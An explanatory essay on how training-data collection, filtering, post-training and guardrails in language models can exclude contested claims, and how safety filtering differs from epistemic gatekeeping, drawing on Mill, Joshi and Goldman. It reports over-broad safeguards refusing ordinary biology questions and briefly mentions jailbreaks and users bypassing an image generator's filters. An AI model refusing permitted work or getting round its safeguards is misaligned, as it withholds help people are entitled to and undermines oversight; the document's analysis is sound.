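# Content-safety filtering and the exclusion of contested information in language models

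## How language models are trained and where information drops out

A large language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. The companies behind them choose the text used to train the models, which requests the chatbots decline and how their answers present disputed topics. Part of that work is safety filtering, which means removing or withholding content because its use could cause harm. Directions for culturing a dangerous pathogen, for example, are hazardous information even if every expert agrees that they are correct.

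Software that filters content for safety can also remove contested claims, meaning claims that informed people dispute, or that most of them reject even though some evidence or serious advocates support them. Epistemic gatekeeping means deciding which claims people get to encounter based on how true, respectable or acceptable those claims are thought to be. A company that filters for safety may also do this without intending to.

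Ball and Hackemann (2026) argue in *Position* that methods built for safety also suit censors. They divide the developer's controls into three layers: choosing the training text, later tuning the model's behaviour, and controlling the model while people use it. Information can also drop out before the first layer, when a crawler fails to collect a page, and web search can bring it back after the third layer.

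### Collecting the text

Most training text comes from the web, and much of it from Common Crawl, a public archive that has gathered pages since 2008. Common Crawl cannot fetch every page, though it does not aim to curate. It ranks sites by harmonic centrality, a score that is higher for sites that can be reached from the rest of the web through fewer links. According to *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (2026), the score guides which sites the crawler visits and how deeply. A small site that few others link to may therefore contribute only a few pages or none, whatever its content.

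Developers add material of their own. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists Common Crawl, pages collected by the company's crawler GPTBot, data from partners, conversations of users who have not opted out, and synthetic text written by other models. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 5, has a similar list and adds physical texts the company acquired.

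Site owners can also limit what goes into training data by posting a file named robots.txt with instructions for crawlers. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) explain in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* that owners can set different rules for crawlers with different purposes. OpenAI has one crawler that collects training text (GPTBot), another for its search engine and a third that fetches a page when a user asks for it. A newspaper can block the first and allow the other two. Some sites make exceptions for paying partners. The Wall Street Journal and Le Monde, among others, allow OpenAI's crawlers but block those of its competitors. Crawlers comply with robots.txt voluntarily, and text from a blocked site can still enter the training data if a user includes it in a chat that the company later trains on.

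At the collection stage, whole sites and publications are left out, usually for reasons unrelated to any particular claim. A model cannot learn from a page that nobody collected, but it may still learn some of the page's content from other sites that quote or paraphrase it. A site's owner can reverse the exclusion by editing one file, but only for models that have not yet been trained.

### Filtering

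Most raw web text is unusable because it is full of menus, spam and duplicates, so developers run it through pretraining filters, which are rules or classifiers that remove documents or sentences before training. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two types. Some filters define what to remove and keep everything else. Examples are blocklists of words or web addresses and toxicity classifiers, which are small models that score text for profanity, insults and threats. Other filters define what to keep and remove everything else. The usual example is the quality filter, which favours text that resembles a chosen reference collection. For GPT-3 the collection included Wikipedia and books; for Meta's first LLaMA model it was pages that Wikipedia cites. The distinction matters for contested claims because an unusual document passes the first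 type of filter unless something in it matches the removal criteria, but passes the second only if it resembles the reference collection.

Few developers publish the whole procedure. The Allen Institute for AI does, and Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, describe it in order for the institute's model family of that name:

1. Start with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl.
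2. Drop addresses on a blocklist of spam and adult sites, then documents that are too short, too long, repetitive, heavy with symbols or not in English. About 39 billion remain.
3. Remove duplicates and near-duplicates, keeping the most recent copy of each near-identical group. This leaves 9.7 billion.
4. Sort what is left into 24 topics, "Politics" among them, and into 20 quality tiers within each topic.
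5. Choose how much of each topic and tier to use.

The last two steps involve more judgement than simple filtering. The team trained the quality classifier on examples of good and bad text. The good examples were answers from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, along with several collections of instructions and chatbot conversations, and the bad examples were ordinary web pages. To set the topic shares, the team trained many small models on different mixtures and chose the mixture they expected to produce the best test scores, which raised the share of science and software pages. Within each topic, the team then repeated the best text and left out the worst. In one example curve, the bottom 40% is removed and the top 5% appears seven times. This repetition can leave a claim outnumbered even if no step removes it.

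Commercial developers disclose much less. OpenAI says it filtered its text "for quality and safety", and that its screening for illegal content may use keyword rules, classifiers, and matching against digital fingerprints of known files. Anthropic describes its removal of illegal content as "active filtering, scoring, moderation, and blocking". Neither summary lists the topics filtered or the cut-off scores.

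At this stage, the developer decides what to exclude, through whoever picks the word list, the reference collection and the threshold. Ball and Hackemann call the resulting change to the model "fundamental". The model cannot produce what pretraining leaves out unless later training or the text it is given supplies it. However, filters act on documents, so a claim removed with one document may remain in another that passes.

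### Pretraining

During pretraining, the model predicts each next token (a word or word fragment) in the remaining text, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, which are billions of internal numbers, to make the actual next token slightly more probable. Olmo 3 was pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens this way. Whatever the finished model retains of a fact is spread across its weights, and it has no stored documents to consult.

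Some claims fade during training without anyone making a decision about them individually. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), a review of rare facts, niche expertise and thinly documented history, explains that a model retains knowledge that appears rarely in the training data more weakly and less reliably than knowledge that appears often. When asked about rare knowledge, the model often outputs a false answer, which hides the gap.

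Retraining a model from scratch is expensive. Pretraining and its follow-up stages took about 47 days for the larger Olmo 3 model, mostly on 1,024 processors, and Ettinger and colleagues put the cost of the full run, including later tuning, at $2.75 million. Further training on a smaller body of text costs far less and can restore some of the missing material.

### Post-training

A pretrained model continues text, but it does not reliably answer questions or refuse them. Post-training teaches it to do both. In the most common method, people compare two answers to the same request and mark the better one. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices, and then adjust the main model so that its answers score higher. Other methods start from written rules. In Anthropic's "Constitutional AI", the model uses a set of principles to criticise and revise its own drafts,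 and the resulting preferences replace human ones. In OpenAI's "deliberative alignment", the model learns a set of policies and reasons about them before it answers.

One reason OpenAI has given for relying on this stage is that filtering the pretraining text cannot by itself deal with harms that depend on context. It gave this reason in the system card (the safety report that accompanies a release) for its 2024 model GPT-4o. A chemistry paragraph that is harmless in a lecture may help someone plan an attack, and a filter on documents has no information about who will read them.

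In post-training, the people who write the principles and the instructions to raters decide what to discourage, as do the raters themselves to some degree. The model can become less likely to say something, or to say it without hedging. Raters who reward caution about one medical rumour may also unintentionally teach the model caution about a whole class of medical questions. Ball and Hackemann describe post-training changes as persistent but shallower than those of pretraining, since further training can remove them and cleverly worded requests can get around them.

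### Controls and additions in use

A chatbot's model usually receives a system prompt, a block of text that comes before the user's first message and that most users never see. The model's developer, or a business that has built a product on the model, writes this text and can use it to set a tone, forbid a subject or supply facts. Simon Willison, who writes a blog on software and AI, quoted part of the system prompt for Claude Opus 5 in August 2026. The passage described a suspension and export controls that came after the model's training data ended. It included instructions to confirm the events if asked and otherwise to give a fair account without personal opinions, as with any current political topic. These few lines both added information and set how the model should discuss it. They do not change the model's weights, and deleting them undoes their effect.

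Guardrails are separate classifiers or rules that check requests, answers or both. They may stop the exchange with a stock message or send the request elsewhere. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June, describes classifiers that react to cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model, and work on building frontier AI. Anthropic explained in its launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), that a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, would answer instead on some topics, and that the classifiers would sometimes catch harmless requests.

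Developers can change guardrails quickly, without retraining the underlying model. Anthropic had revised Claude Fable 5's safeguard on frontier AI work by 11 June, two days after the model's release. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the company cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% in August.

Web search can restore missing information. The software finds pages relevant to the question and adds their text to the model's input for that conversation only, so the model can draw on both the text and its weights. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) proposes an extreme separation of these two sources by replacing the names of people, places and events with placeholders before pretraining. The model then learns language but few facts about named things, and must get those facts from the text it receives. In ordinary products, search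 mostly fills gaps and provides newer information. The search engine's ranking and site owners' robots.txt files determine which pages can reach the model, and the post-trained model still determines how their content is used.

### Absent knowledge, withheld knowledge and omission

Knowledge is absent if the model never learned it, and withheld if the model learned it but does not give it in its answers. Clear cases of absence are hard to find because nobody can list everything in trillions of tokens of training text. *The Geometry of Ignorance* (2026) therefore uses a test set about authors invented for the test, whom no earlier text could have described. The paper warns against inferring ignorance from a refusal, since the model may still hold the answer in recoverable form.

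The clearest cases of withheld knowledge are commercial. According to Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, but vetted organisations get Mythos, which has looser safeguards in certain fields, and everyone else gets Fable. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement for the November versions. If Mythos explains something about a virus that Fable declines to explain, both models have learned it. Political censorship can work the same way, and *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) treats models trained to censor political topics as holding facts they do not reveal. Models also leave some facts unexpressed that nobody meant to suppress. *Inside-Out* (2025) uses the term "hidden knowledge" for any facts that a model encodes but does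 not express, whatever the reason.

The terms "absent" and "withheld" describe the model, while "refusal" and "omission" describe its answer. In a refusal, the user reads that the model will not help, or gets an error, and can look elsewhere. An omission is an answer that appears complete but leaves out or plays down something relevant, so the user has no particular reason to check other sources. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) notes a related division in earlier research between "hard" censorship, such as an error message, and "soft" censorship, such as evasive wording.

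### Four reasons for exclusion, and a fifth cause

Developers exclude material for at least four reasons: they judge it dangerous, false, offensive or low in quality. Each reason calls for a different test. The danger of a text depends on what a reader could do with it, and accuracy increases that danger. Judging whether it is false requires checking the evidence. Whether it is offensive depends on its wording and on who is reading. Quality filters measure how closely a text resembles a reference collection, so they pass fluent falsehoods and may reject accurate reports written in broken sentences.

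In practice the reasons for removing a document are hard to separate. The GPT-4o system card listed child sexual abuse material, hateful content, violence and information on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together as content to filter out. The web pipeline in *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) uses a block on malicious sites, a classifier for "sensitive" content and a quality filter, and a missing document looks the same whichever of them removed it. The fifth cause is rarity, which involves no judgement of the claim.

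In an invented example, most specialists reject the claim that years of using a sleeping pill called Dormavel cause lasting memory loss, but a few neurologists and one small follow-up study support it. A user asks a chatbot about the drug's long-term risks, and the answer lists dependence, falls and daytime drowsiness but does not mention memory. This omission could have any of the following causes.

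- **Rare.** The study sits behind a paywall and the patients' association has few links pointing to it. The claim appears a dozen times in the training text, and the model retains next to nothing of it.
- **Offensive.** Patients discussed the claim at length on a forum, with a good deal of swearing at their doctors. A toxicity classifier removed the threads.
- **Low in quality.** The threads were polite, but misspelt and full of fragments. The quality filter put them in the bottom tier, and the developer discarded that tier.
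- **Judged false.** The text got through and the model learned the claim. In post-training, raters had instructions to prefer answers that match the drug regulator's leaflet, and the sentence about memory cost an answer points. A line in the system prompt could have the same effect.
- **Dangerous.** The model learned the claim here too. But the literature on Dormavel and memory also covers doses that leave a victim unable to resist or remember, so a guardrail passes questions about the drug to a weaker model, which never learned of the dispute.

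In the first three cases, the main model lacks the knowledge, and a web search that finds the study would supply it. In the last two, the model has the knowledge. A more specific question might get the model to state it in the fourth case, but in the fifth, the user would need a different level of access or a narrower guardrail.

The Oversight Board, which reviews content decisions on Meta's platforms, says of its own tests in *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* that outputs alone cannot show whether training data, tuning or a deliberate restriction produced them. Asking the chatbot does not settle the matter either, because the reasons a model gives for its behaviour are, in the Board's words, "not a reliable explanation".

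## How safety filtering differs from epistemic gatekeeping

A developer can train the same classifier to block questions about nerve agents or about a massacre, depending on the training examples. For this reason Ball and Hackemann call alignment methods, the techniques that make a model behave as its makers intend, "purpose-agnostic". To tell whether a developer is filtering for safety or gatekeeping, one has to look at the reason for the rule, its wording, and what users can find out and do about it, because the technique can be the same in both cases.

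Neither "safety filtering" nor "epistemic gatekeeping" implies approval or disapproval. A medical chatbot that never mentions astrology is gatekeeping, but hardly anyone objects. A safety filter that blocks half of an undergraduate biology course has a sound purpose but works badly. The word "censorship" is less useful here because it can apply to both. In *The Censor's Burden*, the philosopher Hrishikesh Joshi adopts a definition of censors as people who try to suppress content because they consider it dangerous, a threat to moral, political or religious orthodoxy, or bad for their own material interests. Weapon designs could be suppressed on the first ground and heresy on the second.

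### Five questions

Safety filtering excludes material because of what someone could do with it, whereas epistemic gatekeeping excludes material because somebody judges it wrong or unacceptable. Working instructions give a reader an ability, while an opinion gives the reader something to accept or reject. Opinions can still do harm in some settings. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argues that newspapers should be free to print the opinion that corn-dealers starve the poor, but that the state may punish someone who delivers it to an excited mob outside a corn-dealer's house, because there the words instigate an attack. In a footnote on the killing of tyrants, he adds that instigation may be punished only if an overt act followed and was at least probably connected to it. These conditions depend on the audience and the moment. A guardrail has some information about both because it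 processes the conversation, but a pretraining filter has none, so a developer who deletes an opinion from the training text can hardly appeal to Mill's exception.

Safety filtering and epistemic gatekeeping differ in how proof that the material is true would affect the case for excluding it. Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defines such hazards as risks from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. A correct bomb design is more dangerous than one with an error in it, so its accuracy strengthens the case for exclusion. If a developer leaves out a claim because it considers the claim false, proof of the claim would remove the reason for leaving it out. A developer might also exclude a remark as offensive whether or not it is true. This is gatekeeping by acceptability, and it is hard to correct because no discovery could count against the rule.

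A rule treats opposed viewpoints alike if it would apply in the same way with the sides swapped. A ban on instructions for sabotaging pipelines meets this test because it applies to every cause, while a ban on claims that pipelines are unsafe favours one side unless claims that they are safe are also banned. Joshi does not count bans on threats, slurs or automated spam as censorship, because their purpose is to stop a type of activity and not a particular claim. But a neutrally worded rule can still have biased results. Mill observed that the people who wanted to outlaw sarcasm and invective wanted this only for attacks on the prevailing opinion, and that the same language in its defence earned praise for "honest zeal". Human raters could reproduce that pattern in a model even if no written rule calls for it.

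The remaining questions are whether the reader can tell that something is missing, and whether anyone can challenge the decision and reverse it. The answers affect how much harm a mistake does, but they don't reveal a developer's purpose, since a company may hide a sound safety rule or publish a partisan one. Mill thought open conflict between half-truths less dangerous than the "quiet suppression" of half the truth, and readers are much less likely to notice an omission than a refusal. He also held that we should rely on human judgement only while the means of correcting it are "kept constantly at hand". A line in a system prompt can meet that standard if someone outside the company can learn that it exists, but a deletion from the training text is much harder to reverse.

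### Three requests about one virus

Three users might ask about the same virus. One wants instructions for making it more dangerous. Another asks about the claim that it escaped from a laboratory, which informed people have disputed for years. A third has heard that the vaccine against it causes infertility, which in this example is false.

| | Instructions for making the virus more dangerous | The claim of a laboratory escape | The false claim about the vaccine |
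|---|---|---|---|
| Why exclude it? | Someone could use it to cause an outbreak | Somebody judges it wrong or disreputable | Somebody judges it false and expects believers to refuse the vaccine |
| Would being true count for or against exclusion? | For: accurate instructions are more dangerous | Against | Against: readers would need to know |
| Does the rule treat opposed viewpoints alike? | Yes, since no viewpoint is at stake | Only if claims of a natural origin face the same standard | Only if it also covers exaggerated claims of safety |

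The instructions clearly warrant safety filtering, although the filter may still work poorly. Anthropic later reduced Claude Fable 5's biology blocks, which suggests that such a classifier can catch a lot of ordinary biology.

Believing that the virus escaped from a laboratory gives nobody the ability to hurt anyone, so a developer who excludes the claim is gatekeeping, substituting its own judgement for an open dispute. A filter for dangerous virology could also narrow this political and historical debate, even if the developer meant to exclude only hazardous information. People need to know roughly what experiments the laboratory carried out to weigh the claim, and the filter may remove those descriptions. A model can avoid most of this problem in its answers by discussing the dispute without giving laboratory protocols, but a pretraining filter that drops whole documents cannot separate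 the two.

The claim that a vaccine causes infertility is harder to classify. People who refuse a vaccine during an epidemic can die and infect others, so a misinformation rule that cites those deaths looks like a safety rule. But the claim causes harm only if readers believe it and act on it, whereas dangerous instructions cause harm when one reader follows them, whatever anybody believes. The developer must also decide that the claim is false before counting refusals as harm, because if the vaccine did cause infertility, many of those readers would have been right to hesitate.

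Mill responded to an early form of this rule. Some of his contemporaries argued that certain beliefs were so useful to society that governments should protect them from attack, whether or not anyone could be certain they were true. He replied that this still assumes infallibility, but about a belief's usefulness instead of its truth. He argued that the usefulness of an opinion is "itself matter of opinion", and that nobody can decide whether people should believe something without considering whether it is true.

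One can test a misinformation rule by applying it to a true report of a rare vaccine side effect. Like misinformation, the report affects people by changing what they believe, and it may also lower the number who accept the vaccine. If the rule excludes the report, the developer is hiding accurate information from patients who are making decisions about their own bodies. If the rule allows it, the rule is excluding other claims because they are false, and it needs the evidence and means of revision that any judgement about truth needs. James Fitzjames Stephen, one of Mill's early critics, was ready to take the first option. Joshi quotes his 1874 reply that one may silence an opinion because it is true, or because its truth is doubtful, without claiming to be infallible. This answers the charge that censors assume they are infallible about truth, but they must still make an equally disputable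 judgement about consequences, and few people would want a chatbot to make that judgement about drug safety.

### Mill's case for hearing false opinions

Mill's argument against silencing opinions applies to a company that selects training text, even though he wrote about governments and public opinion and the company punishes no speaker. He thought the harm fell mostly on the audience, because silencing an opinion robs the people who reject it even more than the people who hold it. The loss is smaller when readers can find the opinion elsewhere and have some reason to look.

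In *On Liberty*, John Stuart Mill gave four grounds for not suppressing an opinion. The opinion may be true, and anyone who denies this assumes they are infallible. If it is false, it may still contain part of the truth that the prevailing view lacks. If the prevailing view is the whole truth, people who never hear it contested will hold it as a prejudice, without understanding the reasons for it. The meaning of the prevailing view may also fade until it no longer affects how anyone lives.

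For the infertility claim, the first ground is weak if there is a lot of good evidence against it. The other grounds are stronger. The rumour might have grown out of a real but minor side effect that the trials failed to record. And a woman who has only ever read that the vaccine is safe will have no answer when a relative brings up the rumour.

Mill raises the objection that governments routinely act on fallible judgement. They levy taxes and fight wars, and nobody tells them to stop because they might be mistaken. He answers that presuming an opinion true because it has survived every opportunity to refute it is very different from assuming it true in order to prevent refutation. In his view, people are justified in acting on an opinion only if others are free to contest it. Even Newtonian physics, he argues, would deserve less confidence if nobody had been free to question it.

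The weakest part of Mill's argument is its timescale. He said that wrong opinions *gradually* yield to fact and argument, but an epidemic may not allow enough time for that. He also admitted that free discussion often hardens partisans, and said that the people it benefits are calmer bystanders. Someone who thinks that most readers of a vaccine rumour are frightened partisans, or that people will die before the rumour is corrected, has a reason to reject his conclusion in that case.

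Joshi defends a more modest version. He allows that censorship may sometimes be right, but argues that a censor who acts to protect other people's beliefs must meet a standard higher than knowledge. Even weak evidence is worth having. If a coin lands heads in nine of ten tosses, it looks biased. A tail on the eleventh toss does not refute that, but it lowers the share of heads from 90% to about 82%, and hiding it would leave others too confident. Knowing something also does not justify blocking later evidence about it. A person who knows where friends are meeting tonight can set off on the basis of that knowledge, but it does not justify switching off their phone.

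The justification for censorship also weakens over time. A censor may be rightly confident in a belief after examining all the evidence available when a ban begins. Years later, someone may have found contrary evidence but had no way to share it, or nobody may have looked because nobody could publish the result. Neither the censor nor the public can rule this out, so both have less reason for the belief than they had at the start. If a ban on disputing Newton had held from 1859, the people it was supposed to protect would never have learned of general relativity.

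This point fits language models rather well in one respect. Weights stay fixed after training, so a model tuned to dismiss a claim keeps dismissing it while evidence accumulates. The damage to research that Joshi describes, though, would require journals, search engines and most of the popular models to exclude the claim at once. If only one developer's chatbot omits it, users have a less complete source of information, but a virologist can still publish.

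Joshi distinguishes "narrow" censorship, which blocks one particular bad argument, such as a doctored table of miscarriage figures, from "wide" censorship, which discourages any evidence against a claim, for example by blocking every report of harm from the vaccine. Narrow censorship is easier to justify, but an argument that fails to support its conclusion sometimes alerts readers to something else, which they would miss if it were blocked. In either case, the censor has to show that a good part of the audience would draw the wrong lesson. Joshi doubts that this is often true, citing psychological research on how people check messages for plausibility. He points to a gentler remedy, in which an expert tells people in advance that they will meet a certain piece of evidence and that it is misleading, which a chatbot can do in two sentences.

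### Goldman's defence of protecting people from evidence

The best-known defense of withholding evidence is a 1991 paper by the epistemologist Alvin Goldman, who coined the term "epistemic paternalism" in it. His main example, as Pritchard (2013) describes it in *Epistemic paternalism and epistemic value*, is that the rules of evidence in American federal courts sometimes keep a category of evidence from jurors because it would probably mislead them. Croce, in *Epistemic Paternalism and the Service Conception of Epistemic Authority*, gives the example of the defendant's record of earlier crimes. A judge who excludes such evidence violates a principle that Goldman rejected, though it sounds almost indisputable. As *Science communication paternalism and spillovers* (2025) quotes it from Goldman, whoever controls the evidence on a question should give the person deciding it everything relevant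 that takes almost no effort or expense to provide. Goldman instead judged a practice by whether it leaves people with more true beliefs and fewer false ones, and he thought withholding evidence can do that.

Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij later gave the idea a more exact form, which Croce summarises. An act counts as epistemic paternalism if it

- interferes with someone's freedom to inquire as they see fit,
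- does so without consulting them, and
- aims to improve what they know or believe.

To be justified, it must also be highly likely, on the available evidence, to benefit everyone affected compared with the relevant alternatives, and moral or practical reasons must not weigh against it.

The comparison with alternatives matters most for chatbots. A developer who keeps the infertility claim out of a chatbot's answers has to show that silence is better for everyone than an answer that states the claim and explains why it is false. Showing that silence is better than repeating the claim as fact is not enough. Pritchard argues for a stricter test, in which paternalists consider the wider value of states such as knowledge as well as true belief. Croce adds understanding. A reader who never encounters the claim may avoid a false belief but understand vaccine safety less well.

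The courtroom also has protections that most chatbots lack. The rules of evidence are public and bind both prosecution and defence. Lawyers for both sides argue over what to admit, and a higher court can overturn the result. Jurors are deciding somebody else's case, and as Pritchard notes, the defendant benefits most from their accuracy. Chatbot users, by contrast, are often making decisions about their own health or vote.

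Goldman required grounds for thinking that whoever does the protecting is an expert. Croce replies that expertise is not enough, because someone who interferes well must also be sensitive to what the other person needs. Croce imagines a mathematics professor who advises a student to work through a famous problem unaided, forgets the advice, and a week later blurts out the solution, which does the student no good. A company that builds language models usually relies on health agencies for its judgement about vaccines, and when it filters training text it knows nothing about the individual reader. *A puzzle of epistemic paternalism*, written about Covid-19, argues that the governments, corporations and social media companies with enough power to control information on a large scale seem to be the least suited to having that control.

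A defender of exclusion can answer that someone always has to choose what to include. *Silencing, Epistemic Injustice, and Epistemic Paternalism* uses the school curriculum as an example of paternalism practiced without asking the pupils. A chatbot that answers in 300 words has to leave out nearly everything, and dividing the space equally is also a choice. If fifty careful studies find no effect on fertility and one flawed study finds an effect, an answer with one paragraph for each side would misrepresent the evidence.

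That is a good reply to a demand for equal space, but it does not justify leaving the claim out. An answer can mention the claim in a sentence, report what specialists think of it and give their main reason for rejecting it. Joshi similarly argues that journal editors do not censor when they reject a paper for poor quality, though they plausibly do when they reject a story to please an advertiser. Selecting by quality is defensible so long as the standard is the same for both sides. Mill would have asked for more than proportional coverage in some cases. He thought that on the great open questions of practical life, the minority opinion has the better claim to encouragement because it represents interests that people are neglecting at the time. This applies far more to a live dispute, such as the origin of the virus, than to a rumour that good studies have tested and failed to support.

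### Whose testimony goes missing

The discussion so far has covered claims and their readers, and the philosopher Miranda Fricker's theory of epistemic injustice adds the people who make the claims. As *Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI* (Kay, Kasirzadeh and Mohamed, 2024) summarizes the theory, testimonial injustice occurs when listeners give someone's word too little credit because of prejudice against their identity. Hermeneutical injustice occurs when a society lacks the concepts people need to understand their experience and explain it to others.

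Their opening example is Flint, Michigan, where the city council decided in 2013 to take its water from a polluted river. Residents reported discoloured, foul-smelling tap water, and the authorities repeatedly dismissed them until academic researchers found alarmingly high levels of lead. A filter that compared claims with official statements would have classed the residents' posts as misinformation just when people needed them.

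Kay and colleagues extend the theory to generative AI in four forms. A model can amplify prejudice from its training data. People can deliberately use a model to fabricate material that discredits a group, as users of an online forum did when they bypassed the filters on Microsoft's image generator to make racist propaganda. A model can misrepresent experiences it lacks the means to interpret adequately, as when an image generator put broad American smiles on Native Americans and Japanese feudal warriors. A model can also give people unequal access to information depending on who they are. In one test Kay and colleagues cite, GPT-3.5 reported fewer deaths on average from an airstrike on alleged Kurdish militants when the question was in Turkish than when it was in Kurmanji, a Kurdish language.

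Not all of these examples count against filtering. To illustrate amplified prejudice, Kay and colleagues cite tests from early 2023 by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, in which GPT-3.5 wrote up 80 of 100 false narratives on request and GPT-4 wrote up all 100. One narrative held that the bereaved parents of the Parkland school shooting were hired actors. Repeating it wrongs the parents, and the remedy is for the model to decline or rebut it, whereas in Flint the remedy would have been to let the residents' reports through. Telling these cases apart requires already knowing whose testimony deserves belief. Kay and colleagues' working definition of a true statement is one that people can verify through adequate evidence or "a robust consensus between relevant social groups", but in Flint the decisive evidence came late, and a consensus among officials and engineers would have been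 wrong. The theory is more useful for identifying who is harmed when a filter makes a mistake. An auditor checking a rule for even-handedness should therefore ask whose writing it removes, as well as which side of a dispute.

*A taxonomy of epistemic injustice in the context of AI* (Mollema, 2025) includes a related wrong, "epistemic domination", Keith Harris's term for a relation in which one party can control what evidence is available to another. Parents have this control over small children, and it need not be unjust if the children benefit. The definition requires only the ability to control evidence, so a developer that controls what millions of people read about a subject meets it even if all its current decisions are sensible.

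### A toolkit that serves either purpose

Ball and Hackemann ask who has that capacity and what it takes to use it. They name two kinds of actor: states, which can compel companies by law, and the companies that train the models. They then compare the three layers of control:

| | Pretraining filters | Post-training | Controls in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Pretraining pipeline | Model weights | The running system |
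| Computing resources | Very high | Moderate to high | Negligible to moderate |
| Technical expertise | High | Moderate to high | Low to moderate |
| Ease of modification | Moderate to difficult | Moderate | Easy |
| Depth of change | Fundamental | Persistent | Superficial |

The cheapest controls available to a censor leave the knowledge in the model, and deeper censorship costs more. Filtering by keyword or web address can remove much of the training text about a particular event, but removing a viewpoint takes a classifier that can recognise it in many different wordings. Better classifiers are making that easier. The same improvement in accuracy that reduces unnecessary refusals, such as to a biology student's question, also helps a government block dissent precisely.

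Their evidence that censors already use these methods comes mostly from journalists and other researchers. Chinese regulators reportedly require developers to prepare sets of questions that a model must refuse. Financial Times reporters watched the Chinese model Yi-large generate an answer critical of Xi Jinping and then replace it with a refusal. Cases like these show that the methods work for political censorship, but not that they work as well for it as for safety filtering, since nobody involved compared how thoroughly a developer can remove a political opinion and a weapon recipe.

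All alignment suppresses or alters some output, so Ball and Hackemann need criteria for which uses count as misuse. They offer two, and meeting either is enough. A use is misuse if it violates internationally recognised human rights, including the freedoms of thought and expression and access to information. It is also misuse if it serves the private interests of a few powerful actors at the expense of users who can neither see the decision nor do anything about it. They concede that societies disagree about cases such as hate speech, and intend the criteria to cover only what counts as misuse on the strictest definition.

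The criteria cover a ruler who hides a massacre and an owner who tunes a chatbot to promote a personal cause. They apply much less clearly to a well-meaning developer who leaves out the laboratory claim because the specialists it consulted thought it disreputable. That developer has no private interest in the omission, and it is doubtful at best that one chatbot's omission violates a right of access to information. Much of the disputed gatekeeping is of this kind, and questions about truth, even-handedness, visibility and reversal suit it better than a test for malice.

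Ball and Hackemann consider objections from opposite directions. Some libertarians would stop alignment work altogether, arguing that nobody expects Microsoft to inspect a radical pamphlet typed in Word. On this view, jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get around a model's restrictions, are a safeguard for freedom, much like virtual private networks for people behind a national firewall. Ball and Hackemann agree that jailbreaks can have this value but reject the conclusion that alignment work should stop, citing reported suicides linked to poorly aligned chatbots and the help that unrestricted models could give to criminals and terrorists. The comparison with Word is also weaker than it looks, because a word processor, unlike a language model, cannot supply the missing steps of a recipe.

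Other critics think the danger is exaggerated. They argue that a government that wants to censor AI can ban foreign models, as China has done, and that courts and laws such as the EU's AI Act make censorship harder in democracies. The possibility of bans shows only that censors have other tools too. The legal argument is stronger, but it depends on states being willing and able to check what models do, including those built abroad. Ball and Hackemann add that the US Constitution would probably stop the government from ordering censorship, but might to some extent protect a private company that chose to manipulate its own model.

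They ask developers to release their alignment policies, methods and data, at least to independent auditors. Where a state is the censor, or regulators can't reach a company, they recommend standard tests that outsiders can run without the developer's help, and enough competing models that dissatisfied users can switch.

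## What companies' written rules exclude

Companies that offer chatbots publish usage policies, which tell customers what they may not do with the model. OpenAI and Anthropic also publish specifications, which describe how the model should behave and which the companies use in training. OpenAI's is the Model Spec. Anthropic's is *Claude's Constitution*, in which Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write that its content "directly shapes Claude's behavior".

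Written rules show what a company wants from its model, or at least what it will admit to wanting. Sometimes they also give the reason, which readers need to tell safety filtering from gatekeeping. The rules cover the model's answers and customers' conduct, but companies disclose far less about what they remove from training text.

OpenAI last revised the Model Spec on 29 October 2026, and Anthropic published its constitution in January 2026. The usage policies quoted here, including those of Google, Meta and xAI, are older. The Future of Free Speech (2025), a think tank at Vanderbilt University that advocates free expression, collected most of them in May and June 2025, and the companies may have reworded them since.

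### Dangerous information

Companies' firmest written rules include bans on helping with weapons. In the October 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) listed "critical and high severity harms" that its models should never facilitate, including terrorism, child abuse and the creation of biological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's constitution mostly sets out principles for the model to reason from, but it also has "hard constraints". *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) gives the ban on helping with bioweapons as an example. These rules are based on harm, so applying them doesn't require settling a dispute about the facts.

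OpenAI also ranked its instructions by authority. The highest, called "root" rules, mostly forbid conduct that could contribute to catastrophe, injure people or break the law, and neither users nor businesses building on the model can lift them. Both can override the lowest, called guidelines, even implicitly. For example, the guideline against swearing, which concerns offence, no longer applies if a user asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate.

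OpenAI separated dangerous content from disputed opinion most clearly in February 2025, when it announced an earlier revision of its Model Spec. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), the company promised users the freedom to explore and debate "without arbitrary restrictions". It said the model should refuse to give instructions for building a bomb but should give thoughtful answers on controversial topics. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a review by the AI blogger Mowshowitz, lists "No topic is off limits" among that version's rules, along with a rule that the model take an objective point of view.

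Other passages are less clear. In October 2025 OpenAI also ruled out using its models for "eroding participation in civic processes". Thousands of fake messages telling voters that their polling station has closed would plainly break this rule. A sincere essay arguing that voting is a waste of time is an opinion, but it might also keep people at home, and the wording leaves it uncertain whether the rule covers it. OpenAI probably had campaigns in mind, since the same sentence mentions "targeted or scaled exclusion".

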